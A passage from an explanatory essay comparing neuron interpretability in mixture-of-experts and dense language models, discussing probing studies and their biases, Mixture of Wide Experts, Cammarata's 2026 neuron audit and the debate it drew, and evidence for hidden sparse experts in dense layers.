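Probes using a single neuron from an MoE expert often had nearly as high an F1 as the best probes using any number of neurons, while single-neuron probes on dense models did much worse on many concepts. The gap between MoE and dense models narrowed as the probes used more neurons. Herbst and colleagues matched most pairs of models by active parameters, but OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about the same number of total parameters and seven times as many active parameters. Models with sparser routing tended to score higher. Mixtral 8×7B, which uses a quarter of its experts per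 token, scored above its dense counterparts but below Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses a sixteenth.

Some of this advantage could come from the test. Taking the best of many experts favours models with more experts, particularly when each score is noisy. Testing each expert only on the tokens routed to it adds noise. An average expert in Mixtral receives 1,250 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 312 for testing, while an average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has only about 78 for testing. If every expert's probe had a true accuracy of 0.90, the best of Mixtral's 8 experts in a layer would score about 0.92 by chance, and the best of Qwen's 128 about 0.98. Scores would then rise with routing sparsity even if the neurons were equally clean. Herbst and colleagues describe only a training set and a test set, so they presumably picked the best expert by its test score, which would leave this bias uncorrected.

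The filter can also upset the balance between examples and non-examples. If the router sends an expert mostly LaTeX, 95% of the expert's filtered tokens might be examples of a LaTeX concept. A probe that predicts "yes" for every token, regardless of the neuron's activation, would then have an F1 of 0.97. The description of the method doesn't mention rebalancing the tokens after filtering. Without rebalancing, the search for the best expert would tend to find cases where the high F1 comes from the router's choice of tokens rather than from the neuron.

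The router arguably contributes to how interpretable an expert's neurons are. A neuron that runs only on LaTeX doesn't need to separate LaTeX from other text, and a researcher who knows the routing can use that. But the neuron's label then holds only for tokens routed to that expert. If the expert receives 30% of the closing brackets in a text, a neuron that detects all of those and nothing else finds 30% of the brackets overall, for an F1 of 0.46. Scoring experts on all tokens, with activations set to zero for tokens they don't receive, would show how much of the advantage remains. Splitting a dense layer's neurons into 64 groups and applying the same search would show how much comes from the number of candidates.

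These objections probably don't account for the whole gap. The gap appears in all four concept categories, and the dense models' failures on some concepts look too large to be noise. It is reasonable to think expert neurons are somewhat cleaner, by an unknown amount.

These results don't settle what SAEs would find, because the probes read neurons inside an expert and most SAEs read the residual stream. If two monosemantic neurons in different experts add vectors to the stream with a cosine similarity of 0.5, their features interfere there. A model with cleaner neurons might even have a more crowded stream, if each neuron writes its own direction and an MoE layer has many more neurons than a dense one.

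### Models designed for readable experts

Some researchers have changed the MoE design to make models easier to interpret. Monet greatly increases the number of experts, which lets users edit what the model can do by choosing which experts are active. MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU neurons and a router that takes their sparsity into account. Both designs aim for experts that each do one thing, but neither makes experts write to separate parts of the residual stream.

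*Mixture of Wide Experts* does separate them, and it includes a rare comparison of what dense and ordinary MoE layers add to the stream. Its language models have 19 layers, each with 768 experts, of which 38 are active per token. Each expert reads the whole stream vector but writes to only one of its 768 coordinates. The ordinary MoE models have the same number of experts, but each expert writes to every coordinate. The dense models use slightly less computation per token than either. Every model trained on 10 billion tokens.

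A language model described each coordinate of the feed-forward output using passages where that coordinate's value was large, then tested the description on new passages. The score was corrected for descriptions that fit other coordinates equally well.

| Architecture | Specificity of coordinates | Language-model loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wide experts | 0.523 | 2.417 |
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.268 | 2.22 |

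The ordinary MoE model has the least readable coordinates, so sparse routing alone did not make the layer's output cleaner. This is consistent with the neuron probes, because an expert with clean neurons can still write to the same coordinates as other experts. *Mixture of Wide Experts* also reports that a TopK SAE trained on the dense model's feed-forward output scored 0.489, slightly below the wide experts' own coordinates without an SAE. An SAE trained on the wide experts' output scored 0.556.

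The dense baseline, however, has unusually few neurons. It has only 455 per layer for 768 coordinates, to match the active computation, while a typical dense layer has about four per coordinate. The ordinary MoE layer has 6,144, or eight per coordinate. Because so few neurons write to it, the dense output may be easier to read than that of a normal dense model. The readability of coordinates also doesn't measure how many features a model has or how well separated they are, because an SAE can recover separate features that lie at an angle to the axes. The scores come from one checkpoint of each architecture.

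### Readable neurons in dense models

Any claim that MoE neurons are cleaner than dense ones depends on how hard dense neurons are to interpret, and several researchers revised that estimate in 2026. In October, Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, a dense model, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by Goodfire. He estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He added that dense and MoE models seem roughly similar.

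Nick Cammarata had helped establish the opposite view. In 2023 he started a project at OpenAI that found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. He now thinks that most apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons start responding to additional, related things during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself". A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and car fronts, and he thinks it detects V-shaped outlines.

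The newsletter thezvi points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The models, the tools and the standard for what counts as one job all changed. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* offers a better comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of 500 neurons sampled from GPT-2 XL. Much of the increase therefore comes from applying better tools or a looser standard to the same network.

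The main dispute is over how loose the standard should be. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Nanda also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary. He says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single thing, and he advises against relying on the exact figure.

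Cammarata's results and the probe results could both be right, because they use different tests. Herbst and colleagues chose the concepts in advance, while Cammarata looks at what a neuron responds to and then searches for a description. The V-shape neuron has a single function by his standard but would fail both a probe for cats and a probe for cars. If dense neurons have coherent functions that don't match a researcher's list of concepts, probing would underestimate how coherent they are. Routing might then make neurons match familiar concepts better without making them more coherent.

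Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studies the neurons of an MoE model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations on each forward pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one kind of use, or one that far outweighed the others in its effect, but some were polysemantic. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy, though even an overly broad description can easily pass this test. In a more informative test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. These results support the view that MoE neurons are readable, but they don't show that dense neurons are less readable.

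Other evidence suggests that neurons can be readable without routing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in the dense model Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of a Gospel. It is polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it promotes the word "John" in both cases.

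*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that feed-forward neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents can. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's subject-verb agreement. If neurons in dense models are this usable, MoE models have less room to improve on them, and the large gap in the probing study is harder to explain by superposition alone.

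### Hidden experts in dense layers

Dense and MoE models might also have similar features because dense layers already compute sparsely. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) tested whether an MoE layer can imitate a trained dense one. It took the middle feed-forward layer from each of three small dense models, the largest with 410 million parameters, and trained new dense and MoE layers to reproduce its output. The MoE layers, which had 10,000 or 100,000 experts, could match the accuracy of the new dense ones with fewer active neurons.

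When Boix-Adsera replaced the real activations with random Gaussian vectors of the same mean and covariance, the MoE layers had no significant advantage on Pythia-410M. So the original layer's weights alone don't explain the advantage, and real activations must have structure beyond their mean and covariance that a router can use.

Boix-Adsera proposes that this is the same sparse structure that SAEs rely on. In the simplest case, every input is one of d directions at right angles to each other, and the layer only has to copy it. An MoE layer can do this with d experts of one neuron each, running one expert per input, whereas a dense layer needs d neurons and runs all of them every time. He proves a more general version for inputs that combine several directions, as long as the directions are nearly at right angles.

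On this account, the sparse features are already in the dense model's residual stream, and routing uses them to save computation. Training an MoE model would then change which parameters process a feature more than it changes the features themselves. The experiment is too limited to establish this, because its MoE layers have far more experts than MoE language models in use and were trained to copy a dense layer inside a dense model. An MoE model trained from the start could still learn different features, and testing this would require training SAEs on matched dense and MoE models.
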